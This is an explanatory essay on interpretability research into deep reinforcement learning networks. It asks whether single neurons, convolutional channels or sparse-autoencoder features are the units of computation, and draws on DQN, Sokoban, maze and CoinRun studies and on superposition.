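# Whether single neurons or features are the units of computation in deep reinforcement learning networks

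## How a deep Q-network computes, and what a label on part of it claims

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the state of a game and estimates, for each available action, the reward that will follow. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, using only the screen pixels, the score, the end-of-game signal and the set of possible actions. Researchers who study such networks often label individual neurons, calling one a "ball detector" and another "ghost nearby", but they disagree about how much these labels explain. One view is that single neurons are the working parts. Another is that the working parts are features, which are weighted combinations of neurons that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can extract. A third is that the computation lies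 in the joint activity of many neurons rather than in any single one. Anyone who wants to predict how the network will play on an unfamiliar screen, or to correct one bad habit without changing the rest of its play, has to assume that one of these views is right.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that plays) learns by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward, but it is never told which action was right. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) defines the goal as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every further time step. Some methods adjust the policy directly, while others, including the DQN, estimate returns and use the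 estimates to choose actions. A DQN estimates the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. Many experiments on labelled neurons used policy networks or language models, so their findings apply to a DQN only by inference.

### From a game frame to an action

Suppose the game is *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The network of Mnih and colleagues takes the last four frames as input, each converted to greyscale, then shrunk and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels. The input includes several frames because one frame does not show which way a ghost is moving.

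The first convolutional layer has 16 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, 8 by 8 pixels in this layer, that slides over the image in steps of 4 pixels. At each stop it computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, and a rectifier (ReLU) replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Each filter makes 20 by 20 stops, so the layer outputs 6,400 numbers. A second convolutional layer processes those numbers in the same way with 32 filters, each 4 by 4, and outputs 2,592 numbers. A fully connected layer of 256 units follows. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers and applies a ReLU to it.

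Write $h_i$ for the output of unit $i$ in this last hidden layer. The Q-values are weighted sums of these outputs:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_{ai}\,h_i+b_a$$

Here $w_{ai}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to action $a$, and $b_a$ is a constant. Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025), in *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the readout the same way, but without the constant. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that during training it sometimes acts at random to explore.

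This last step is simple enough to do by hand. Unit $i$ adds $w_{ai}h_i$ to the Q-value of action $a$, so for two actions $a$ and $b$

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\sum_i (w_{ai}-w_{bi})\,h_i+b_a-b_b$$

and only the differences between a unit's weights bear on the choice. Say a ghost stands to the left, a "ghost" unit outputs 2, and everything else in the layer adds up to 5 for "left" and 4 for "right". If the unit's weights are −1 for "left" and 0 for "right", the Q-values come to 3 and 4, and the player goes right. Set the unit to zero and they are 5 and 4, and the player walks into the ghost. Now let the weights be −1 for both actions. The Q-values are 3 and 2 with the unit and 5 and 4 without it: the unit moves every estimate, and the player goes left either way.

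DQNs vary in size. *MinAtar* (2019), a set of simplified Atari games for quick experiments, comes with a DQN that has one convolutional layer with 16 filters and 128 fully connected units. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) compares brain scans with networks including a baseline DQN and two stronger descendants, Ape-X and SEED. The baseline has three convolutional layers and 512 fully connected units. Ape-X and SEED split the last hidden layer into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action over the others. A unit in the value stream adds the same amount to every Q-value, so it cannot change the agent's choice on that frame, whatever its label.

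### The training target

After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it sees a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

or just $r$ if the game is over. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error $(y-Q(s,a))^2$, averaged over past steps drawn at random from a memory of earlier play. The target contains the network's own later estimate, so the right-hand $Q$ comes from an older copy of the weights that stays fixed for a while; otherwise the target would shift with every update. (The operator is max, the largest of the Q-values. Davelouis and colleagues print arg max in their loss, evidently a slip, since arg max returns an action and not a number.)

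This error depends on the hidden layer only through the Q-values, not on what any hidden unit stands for, and many different hidden layers give the same Q-values. Suppose one unit activates only near ghosts. Copying it into an unused slot and halving the outgoing weights of both copies gives the network two ghost units without changing any Q-value or the error. The same role could be divided among twenty units. Arulkumaran and colleagues credit the DQN with learning visual features that jointly encode objects, their movements and their interactions, with only the goal of a higher score. That could be true whether the network has one unit per object or no such units at all.

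This freedom is limited because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so one cannot rotate or blend a layer's units at will without affecting the rest of the network. Single units are therefore not an arbitrary way to divide the layer, even if the training target does not require a readable division.

A label also applies to only one trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that the same architecture and training procedure were used for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. Finding a "ball detector" at some position in a *Pong* network is no evidence about the unit at the same position in a *Breakout* network.

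### Units, directions and codes

The terms below recur throughout the dispute. The examples are invented and come from *Pong*, where two paddles return a ball.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One neuron, which outputs one number (its activation) | Unit 12 of the last hidden layer outputs 2.3 on this frame |
| Channel | The units in a convolutional layer that apply the same filter at different places | One filter responds to a small bright square; its 400 units cover 400 places where the ball might be |
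| Direction | A fixed weighted combination of the units in a layer | 0.8 × unit 12 + 0.6 × unit 40 rises with the height of the ball |
| Local code | One unit carries one property | Unit 12 gives the height of the ball and varies with nothing else |
| Sparse code | Few units are active on any one frame | Ten of 256 units are active with the ball at the top, and mostly a different ten with the ball at the bottom |
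| Distributed representation | Many units carry each property, and each unit takes part in carrying many | The height of the ball shows only in 200 units taken together, all of which also vary with the paddles |
| Ablation | Replacing the activation of a unit, a group or a direction by a fixed or borrowed value, and measuring what changes | Hold unit 12 at zero for a whole game and compare the scores |

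A feature is a direction that someone claims represents one property, such as "the ball is about to pass the paddle". A layer can hold more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

The number of active units in a layer does not show whether each unit represents a single property. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained policy networks that have the DQN's convolutional layers but do not compute Q-values. When Norton froze the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the later layers, agents for a deterministic version of *Pong* used between one and three of the 64 units in the next layer. When the convolutional layers were also trained, 55 to 64 units were active. (A unit counted as active if its average output exceeded 0.01, a low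 threshold.) Norton estimates that *Pong* has roughly five state variables, the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddles. Three units are too few for each variable to have its own, so the network with frozen layers either does without some variables or combines several in one unit.

### Three senses of "unit of computation"

Part of the disagreement arises because "unit of computation" can mean three things. It can mean a part of the architecture, such as a neuron, a channel or a layer. Neurons are units in this sense by construction. It can also mean a part with its own causal role, so that changing it alone changes the output in a specific way. A direction can be a unit in this sense even though no designer specified it. Finally, it can mean a part that a correct explanation needs to name. Suppose a *Pong* network estimates where the ball will cross the paddle's line, and 80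 neurons jointly carry that estimate. An explanation of the network's play has to mention the estimate but could leave out the individual neurons. Conversely, a neuron whose output raises all Q-values by the same amount has a causal role, but an explanation of why the paddle went up doesn't need to mention it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons or layers. Early work followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Researchers then found that single neurons, artificial and biological, tend to respond to several unrelated things. According to the review, nobody yet has a satisfying definition of the features that should replace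 neurons and layers as the units.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns an input into one number, including a neuron, a channel, a direction or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This definition suits the paper's aim of scoring all sorts of labels on one scale. It would make the question about DQNs trivial, because neurons and features would both count as units by definition. The table therefore uses "unit" to mean one neuron.

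### What "ghost nearby" may mean

A researcher who labels a unit "ghost nearby" may be making any of three claims. The *activation claim* is that the unit activates when, and only when, a ghost is near. The *effect claim* is that its activation changes the Q-values in the way a nearby ghost should change them. The *exclusivity claim* is that no other part of the network has the same function.

The activation claim has two parts, that a unit activates whenever the concept in its label is present and that it activates only then. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary neuron that activates on pictures of pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, but the bear, monkey and flamingo don't activate it. The label "dog" fails the second part, because the cat activates the neuron too. Only "pet"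 satisfies both. Perhaps the most common check in practice is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This tests only the second part, so it favours labels that are too broad. Sharkey and colleagues stress a worse weakness, which is that the strongest inputs often suggest a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

The effect claim for "ghost nearby" depends on how a ghost should change the Q-values, which varies with the situation. In *Ms. Pac-Man* the score does not drop when a ghost catches the player, so danger affects the Q-values only through the loss of future points. Ghosts also become edible for a while after the player eats a power pellet, and then a ghost to the left is a reason to go left. In the readout formula $h_i$ is never negative and the weights are fixed, so a unit in the last hidden layer always pushes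 a given Q-value in the same direction. A unit that activated for every nearby ghost, whatever its side and whether or not it was edible, would push in the wrong direction much of the time unless other units corrected it. The better a unit in that layer satisfies the activation claim for "ghost nearby", the less it can satisfy the effect claim on its own. A unit labelled "dangerous ghost on the left" might satisfy both.

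Testing a claim about an effect requires an intervention. The clearest successes among recent examples come from transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained on board games and puzzles. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sets up the test well for a transformer that plays Othello. If a neuron stands for "this square is legal because of that diagonal", then zeroing it should make the network less likely to choose the square when the diagonal makes it legal, and should matter much less when a row does. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Sudoku. On 1,000 boards with two cells that each had only one possible digit left, the experimenters replaced the output of the neuron or neurons tied to one cell with its average. The probability of that cell's digit fell by 0.59, while the raw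 score of the other cell's digit barely changed. This confirms the claimed effect in the Sudoku transformer, but not in a DQN.

The activation claim can hold while the other two fail. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes such a case in a language model with specially built layers, where one readable unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Removing the unit's output changed the model's next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of log-probability), a negligible amount. The paper's explanation is that training had spread the same feature redundantly over many units, so the label reliably indicated when the feature was present but was a poor guide to what the unit did alone.

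The same thing can happen in a DQN, at least in principle. In the earlier example, the ghost is on the left, and the rest of the layer contributes 5 to "left" and 4 to "right". If two identical ghost units each output 2 with a weight of −1 on "left", the Q-values are 1 and 4, and the player goes right. Zeroing either unit changes the Q-values to 3 and 4, so the player still goes right. Zeroing both changes them to 5 and 4, so the player goes left and meets the ghost. Each unit has the effect its label implies, but neither is exclusive, because the other has the same effect. A third unit that activates on exactly the same frames but whose outgoing weights are all zero would satisfy the activation claim equally well, though no Q-value would depend on it.

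## The case for single units

The best argument for treating single neurons as the units of computation is that the ReLU acts on each one separately. In a layer's activation space, where each neuron has its own axis, the ReLU therefore treats those axes differently from all other directions. Neurons are also the easiest candidates to identify, though that doesn't make them the right ones. The architecture defines them, researchers can read their outputs directly, and finding them doesn't require training a second network.

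### What the rectifier does to turned axes

In a simple example, two tiny networks for *Pong* estimate the value of the action "up". This value is $b-p$, where $b$ is the height of the ball and $p$ is the height of the paddle, both positive. Network A has one unit for $b$ and one for $p$, and computes $Q_{\text{up}}=b-p$. Network B represents the same information along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Its unit $s$ receives $(b+p)/\sqrt2$ and its unit $d$ receives $(b-p)/\sqrt2$, and it computes $Q_{\text{up}}=\sqrt2\,d$.

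| Frame | A's units after the ReLU | $Q_{\text{up}}$ in A | B's units after the ReLU | $Q_{\text{up}}$ in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=3,\ p=1$ | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2.83 and 1.41 | 2 |
| $b=1,\ p=3$ | 1 and 3 | −2 | 2.83 and 0 ($d$ received −1.41) | 0 |

Without the ReLU, A and B would agree on every frame. For a layer $h$, readout weights $W$ and any invertible matrix $M$ that changes the axes,

$$Wh=(WM^{-1})(Mh)$$

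so new weights make up for new axes, and a linear readout is indifferent to the choice. The ReLU is not. Axes can change without consequence only if $\mathrm{ReLU}(Mz)=M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every input $z$ to the layer. Try a $z$ that is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest: the equation then rules out negative numbers in $M$. Now try a $z$ that is 1 for unit $i$ and −1 for unit $j$. In row $k$ the left side is $\max(0,M_{ki}-M_{kj})$ and the right side is $M_{ki}$, and these agree only if $M_{ki}$ or $M_{kj}$ is zero. So each row has a single non-zero entry, which means that each new unit is just an old one, rescaled.

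This argument is a reason to examine units before arbitrary directions, but it does not establish that training puts one readable property on each axis. An engineer could repair network B by adding a third unit, $d'$, that receives $(p-b)/\sqrt2$, and changing the readout to $\sqrt2\,(d-d')$, which correctly gives −2 on the second frame. A DQN with 256 units in its last hidden layer probably has room for many such additions. The existing unit $d$ is also readable. After the ReLU, it gives the ball's height above the paddle (up to a constant factor), or zero if the ball is lower, which is roughly what a player needs to know. Someone looking for "ball height" would find it in A but not in B, and might wrongly conclude that B has no readable units. Experiments are needed to determine whether the units in a trained network have sensible labels.

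In a DQN, the argument applies to every hidden layer, because each ends in a ReLU, but not to the last step, which computes the Q-values linearly from the last hidden layer. For that step, a linear combination of neurons in that layer is as good a unit of computation as a single neuron.

### Logical labels in Blackjack and LunarLander

Few people have labelled neurons in a DQN. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) did so in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for Blackjack and for a four-action version of LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. For a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control, they used PPO, which trains a policy directly. The networks are small, with 64 units per hidden layer, and the labels are for the second hidden layer.

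The Blackjack network receives three values: the player's sum, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has a usable ace. The LunarLander network receives the craft's position, velocity, angle and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of simple statements about these variables, such as "the player's sum is 17" or "the craft is drifting right at between 0.1 and 0.2". For each neuron, a search program then combined up to five statements with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matched the neuron's activity over 10,000 sampled states. They left out neurons active in 5% of the states or fewer.

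The matching score is the Jaccard index. If $N$ is the set of states in which the neuron is active and $C$ the set in which the formula is true, then

$$J=\frac{|N\cap C|}{|N\cup C|}$$

Suppose a neuron is active in 100 states, a formula is true in 90, and 80 states are in both sets. The union has 110 states, so the score is 80/110, or 0.73. The score is lower when a label is too broad or too narrow, so it covers both parts of the activation claim.

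Some of the Blackjack neurons scored very well. The last column below is the neuron's weight on "stick" (take no more cards) minus its weight on "hit" (take another), since only the difference affects the choice.

| Neuron | Formula, in words | Jaccard | Stick minus hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | The player's sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | +0.214 |
| 17 | The dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.112 |
| 6 | The player's sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | +0.267 |
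| 13 | The player's sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.459 |
| 60 | The player has 20 or 21, with conditions on the ace and the dealer's card | 0.60 | +0.120 |

All five neurons favour the appropriate action. Neuron 13, for example, has negative weights on both actions, but the weight on "stick" is more negative, so a low sum favours drawing a card. In LunarLander, neuron 19 is active when either leg touches the ground, and neuron 41 is active when the craft is nearly upright with its left leg in the air. The PPO network for continuous control had similar neurons.

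Jiang and colleagues tested the labels by changing the states. When they changed the player's hand from 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 fell from 2.04 to −1.03 and the network switched from sticking to hitting. (The negative figure is presumably the weighted sum before the rectifier.) In LunarLander, they moved the craft from the right of the pad to the left. Neuron 5 fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the network switched from firing the left engine to firing the main one. Two other Blackjack cases also matched the labels' predictions. They conclude that the labels capture the network's decision logic and provide a practical way to control it.

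That conclusion goes further than the test supports. In every case the experimenters changed the input variable named in the label and never set the neuron itself. Any competent player would switch to "hit" with a hand of 14 against a 9, so the switch doesn't show what neuron 28 contributed. The new hand also alters every other neuron that depends on the player's sum. The test therefore supports only the activation claim, on a few more states. To test the effect claim, the experimenters would need to leave the hand at 20 and set neuron 28 to zero, or deal the 14 and hold the neuron at 2.04. The paper lists weights that run directly from these neurons to the actions, so if the layer uses a ReLU, zeroing the neuron would cut the lead of "stick" over "hit" by 2.04 × 0.214, or about 0.44. The choice would flip only if the lead was smaller than that, which readers can't check because the paper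 gives no Q-values.

Jiang and colleagues also did not run their search on random mixtures of the 64 neurons, a comparison that would help test the ReLU argument. Blackjack has only a few hundred states, so a five-part formula might fit many mixtures too. High scores for neurons would favour single units only if the mixtures scored clearly lower.

### A plan stored in channels

A comparison of roughly this sort exists for a policy network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. It outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the state's value, but no Q-values. It is convolutional and recurrent, carrying a hidden state from one move to the next.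 Each input pixel is one square of a 10 by 10 board, and the hidden state keeps that layout. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, so it holds 32 numbers per square.

The experimenters tried three ways of reading the agent's next move from these numbers: the best single channel, the best feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the 32 numbers, and a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the channels with weights fitted to predict the move. They scored each by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases caught). For "left", the channel scored 85.1, the autoencoder feature 76.2 and the probe 85.0. For "right", the scores were 91.7, 85.8 and 92.2. Across the four directions, the channels beat the autoencoder features by 5.9 points on average, though the lead for "down" works out to only about one point. For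 the positions of the target squares, the channels and autoencoder features scored about the same, at 97.8 and 98.0.

The probe's scores are stronger evidence than the autoencoder's, because the probe can use every channel. If "left" were spread over many channels, the probe should beat the best single channel by a wide margin, but it gained at most half a point for "left" and "right" and about three points for "down". The autoencoder's lower scores may be due to the particular autoencoders, which the experimenters chose partly by eye. The network also has to deliver the next move to its output anyway, so a channel dedicated to that move in the last layer is less surprising than one for a plan many moves ahead.

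In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the longer plan in the same network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 20 that trace the future path of a box. In a "right" channel, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will go right. Another 10 channels trace the agent's own path, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, 8 are for the next move, 8 are for the positions of objects, and 21 are channels they could not label.

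In their ablation, they set a channel's stored value to zero before each step and let the network recompute it from the current board, which wiped the channel's memory but kept its activations close to normal. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also wiped 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

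They then edited activations according to the labels to try to change the agent's next action. The table shows the success rate over 10,000 moves, alongside the scores for edits based on the 2024 study's linear probes.

| What the experimenters edited | Edits to the channels | Edits along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Path of a box | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Path of the agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Next move, marked at the agent's square | 98.9% | – |
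| Next move, copied to all squares | 99.7% | – |

Unlike the Blackjack test, these edits change the activations and not the board, so they are relevant to the effect claim. They are also relevant to the choice between units and mixtures. A probe is a mixture chosen to predict well, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it does worse here because it gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the path. They give a simpler explanation for the low score on the agent's path, which is that the channels for that path matter only while the agent is not pushing a box.

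Once the channels had labels, the weights between them made sense too. Some weights lengthen a planned path by one square per pass, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Others let the stronger of two competing directions suppress the weaker. When the experimenters zeroed the weights between "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-lengthening weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. For this test they also replaced its output stage, which accepts only the original size. This may be the best evidence for single channels in any of these studies, because labels that merely matched the activations would not have shown which weights to increase.

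The network also provides an approximate control for the argument about axes. Its first two convolutional layers have no nonlinear step between them, and the 2025 paper notes that their individual weights therefore have no privileged axes. To interpret these layers, the experimenters had to multiply them together into one filter running from the pixels to the recurrent part. In the recurrent part, where the labels worked, nonlinear functions act on each channel separately, as a ReLU does. Unlike ReLUs, however, these functions allow negative outputs. In the 2024 results, one channel in the last layer is positive on unsolved targets and boxes and negative on solved targets, so its sign represents two properties for which the autoencoder has separate features. A DQN's ReLU units cannot output negative numbers, so it would need two units to represent both properties, like the repaired network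 B.

This is less clearly evidence for *single* units, because the ablations and most of the edits were to groups of channels. The 20 box channels include 3 for up, 6 for down, 5 for left and 6 for right. Some channels for the same direction have different roles. If two boxes are to cross the same square at different times, a long-term channel holds the second crossing until the first is over. The labels also fit the channels only loosely. In a regression on features of the board and of future moves, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66% for box channels, 48% for channels that combine directions and 40% for unlabelled channels. The paper calls these lower bounds, because a linear fit misses gradual changes in activation, but the gap between 48% and 40% is small.

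### One activation out of 32,768

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to studying a single unit in the strict sense. It examines a convolutional policy network that earlier researchers had trained with PPO to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

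A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 units, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of the channels mark the position of the cheese. To check, they replaced the activations of those 11 with the ones the network computes for a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's preferred action there in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

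Next they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a large value that they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often ignored the cheese and went towards the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited unit. This is very direct evidence of an effect, and the label predicted its direction. The edit worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top right corner.

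The edit does not show that the network relies on channel 55. Mini and colleagues measured how readily the agent takes the direct path to a chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the squares of a 13 by 13 maze. Editing channel 55 gave 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These averages include squares that the agent would have headed for anyway. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the cheese must also affect the agent through routes outside the 11 channels. Mini and colleagues describe the representation as redundant and distributed. In the terms used earlier, the effect claim holds for channel 55, but the exclusivity claim fails.

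*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, another project on this network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to directions of movement, such as up or right. When the cheese was outside the training corner, these channels often pointed toward the corner instead of the cheese. Here again, many channels share a readable label.

### How much the grid contributes

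The Sokoban and maze agents both have convolutional layers and play on a grid, and a sceptic can object that this combination produces channels with clear individual meanings by design. Each convolutional channel is a map, so the architecture already represents where something is, and the channels only have to divide up what is there. Sokoban suits this architecture almost perfectly because each square is one pixel, the hidden state is laid out like the board, and there are only four directions to represent.

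The objection is right about location but weaker for channels, because convolution does not stop the 32 numbers at a given square from mixing properties. "Box goes right" could have been a combination of 20 channels at every square, and the probe would then have far outperformed single channels. Jiang and colleagues' networks have no convolutional layers, but their inputs make single-unit detectors easy to learn for another reason. The player's sum enters the network as a ready-made number, so a unit needs little more than a threshold to detect high sums.

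Better evidence that the grid is not enough comes from a convolutional agent whose later layers had no channel specific to a single object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes this agent, which was also trained with PPO and must collect a blue, a green and a red key in a maze before it reaches a gem. The same channels in the later layers responded to all four objects, at different levels. When the experimenter swapped one object for another at the end of a corridor, the channels' average activations were higher or lower but followed nearly the same course over the episode (correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in the two layers tested). The agent normally went to the blue key first, in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of these layers made it go to the green key first, in 94% of trials.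 Sparse autoencoders trained on those layers did not find a separate feature for each key either. The first layer, however, had five channels that each detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, and five that did the same for red keys.

So convolution on a grid does not guarantee readable channels. This answers the sceptic, but it also weakens the view that single units are the working parts. The agent with one kind of target had channels for it, while the agent with four had later-layer channels that the targets shared. The post suggests that the number of goals makes the difference. This is a conjecture, since it rests on one compressed network and mostly on a single checkpoint from its training. If it is right, there is less reason to expect a "ghost nearby" unit in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player has to deal with ghosts, dots and power pellets at once.

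All of the evidence from channels applies to an Atari DQN only by inference, and the inference is safer for some layers than for others. The convolutional layers of the 2013 network keep a coarse map of the screen (9 by 9 positions after the second layer), so readable channels there would not be very surprising. The fully connected layer that follows has no map, so a unit's weights there must determine both what it responds to and where. The only labels above that come from a fully connected layer are those for Blackjack and LunarLander, and nobody tested them by changing a neuron.

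## The case for learned features

Even if no single unit in a layer represents "ghost nearby", a weighted combination of units might. On this view, such combinations are the network's units of computation, and an algorithm can find them in the activations without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for.

A 2020 experiment studied a policy network trained with PPO, rather than a DQN, on the platform game CoinRun. The agent has to get past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin, and a program generates each level afresh. The network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of its chance of success. For a few thousand frames, the researchers calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers raised or lowered that estimate. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation to these values, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding up a few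 fixed patterns in varying amounts. Each pattern is a direction across the layer's 32 channels, and several matched recognisable things, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

To test the label on a direction $v$, the researchers rewrote the next layer's weights so that, in place of the activations $h$, it in effect received

$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

which removes whatever lies along $v$. If the label "buzzsaw" is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that the agent failed because of each obstacle.

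| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit was highly specific but incomplete. Truly invisible buzzsaws did far more damage than the edit did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The effect claim holds for this direction, but the exclusivity claim fails.

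The result is weaker evidence on the choice between units and combinations than it might seem, because the directions lay close to single channels. Removing the buzzsaw direction was roughly the same as disconnecting one channel. The factorisation had picked out useful channels and had hardly any mixtures to separate.

Interpretable directions were also more common when training was more varied. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the directions to be interpretable when the agent trained on only 100 levels, against 84% with 100,000 levels. The researchers were not fully blind to the number of levels, and they called the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven. If the link is real, labels of any kind would be hard to apply to a DQN trained on an Atari game, because it trains on the same few screens over and over.

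### Why a layer might hold more features than units

The argument for looking beyond single channels starts from the premise that there are far more concepts worth representing than neurons to represent them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists this premise along with two related ones, that some concepts matter more than others and that each concept is rarely present. A network with one unit per concept would then leave most units idle most of the time and have no room for the remaining concepts. It can represent more concepts by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

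A layer with two units can carry three properties this way. Suppose the properties have the directions $(1,\,0)$, $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, the units hold 1 and 0. To read out each property, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and that property's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct readout of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two properties are present together, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the readout is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both properties appear at half strength. When each property is present on 5% of frames, independently of the others, two or more are present together on only 0.7% of frames. When each is present on half the frames, this happens on half of them, which is too often for the arrangement to be useful.

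*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks find arrangements like this by training. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the toy network squeezes a list of properties $f$ into a smaller number of units $x$ and then tries to recover it:

$$x=Wf,\qquad f'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x+b)$$

The experimenters control how often each property is zero and how heavily they weight errors on it. When the properties were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network dropped only the least important. *Toy Models of Superposition* also reports that, in some limited cases, networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. One can then think of the network as imitating a much larger one that has a separate neuron for every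 feature, which makes features candidates for the units of computation.

Unlike the toy network's hidden units, those in a DQN cannot output negative numbers. Feature directions made only of positive weights cannot cancel as those in the example do, so every overlap slightly raises the other features' readings, and a negative bias would have to remove the excess. This leaves less room for overlap, though a wide layer can still hold many overlapping features.

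Whether the premises hold for a DQN depends on the game. *Pong* has only about five state variables by Norton's estimate, so the network has plenty of units for them. Norton also removed the active units of the layer after the convolutions in policy networks for *Pong*. The score fell to −21, the worst possible, whether the network had one active unit or 64, so even a single unit could carry everything the later layers needed. The premises are more likely to hold for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Ghosts are nearly always on the screen, so "ghost" is a common property, but "edible ghost to the left at this junction" is rare, and there are many such combinations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), properties that are common, important or in need of precision tend to get cleaner directions, while rare and unimportant ones share directions. A dangerous ghost nearby is important enough that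 it might well get a clean direction.

Another reason to expect few features in the last hidden layer is that it feeds only the Q-values. If there are nine joystick positions, the layer affects the output only through nine weighted sums. If an edible ghost and a row of dots both raise the value of "left" by the same amount, the readout doesn't require the layer to represent them separately.

### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

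If features do overlap, a researcher who sees only the mixed activations has to recover the directions from them. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rebuilding each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The TopK version fixes how few. With a layer of 512 units, a dictionary of 2,048 entries and $k=50$, it works as follows:

$$u=W_{\text{enc}}(h-b),\qquad z=\mathrm{TopK}(u,50),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

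1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the 512 activations $h$ and computes 2,048 scores $u$, one for each dictionary entry.
2. TopK keeps the 50 largest scores and sets the other 1,998 to zero. What remains, $z$, is the list of feature activations.
3. The decoder multiplies each of the 50 surviving scores by its entry's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results and the offset to get the reconstruction $\hat h$.
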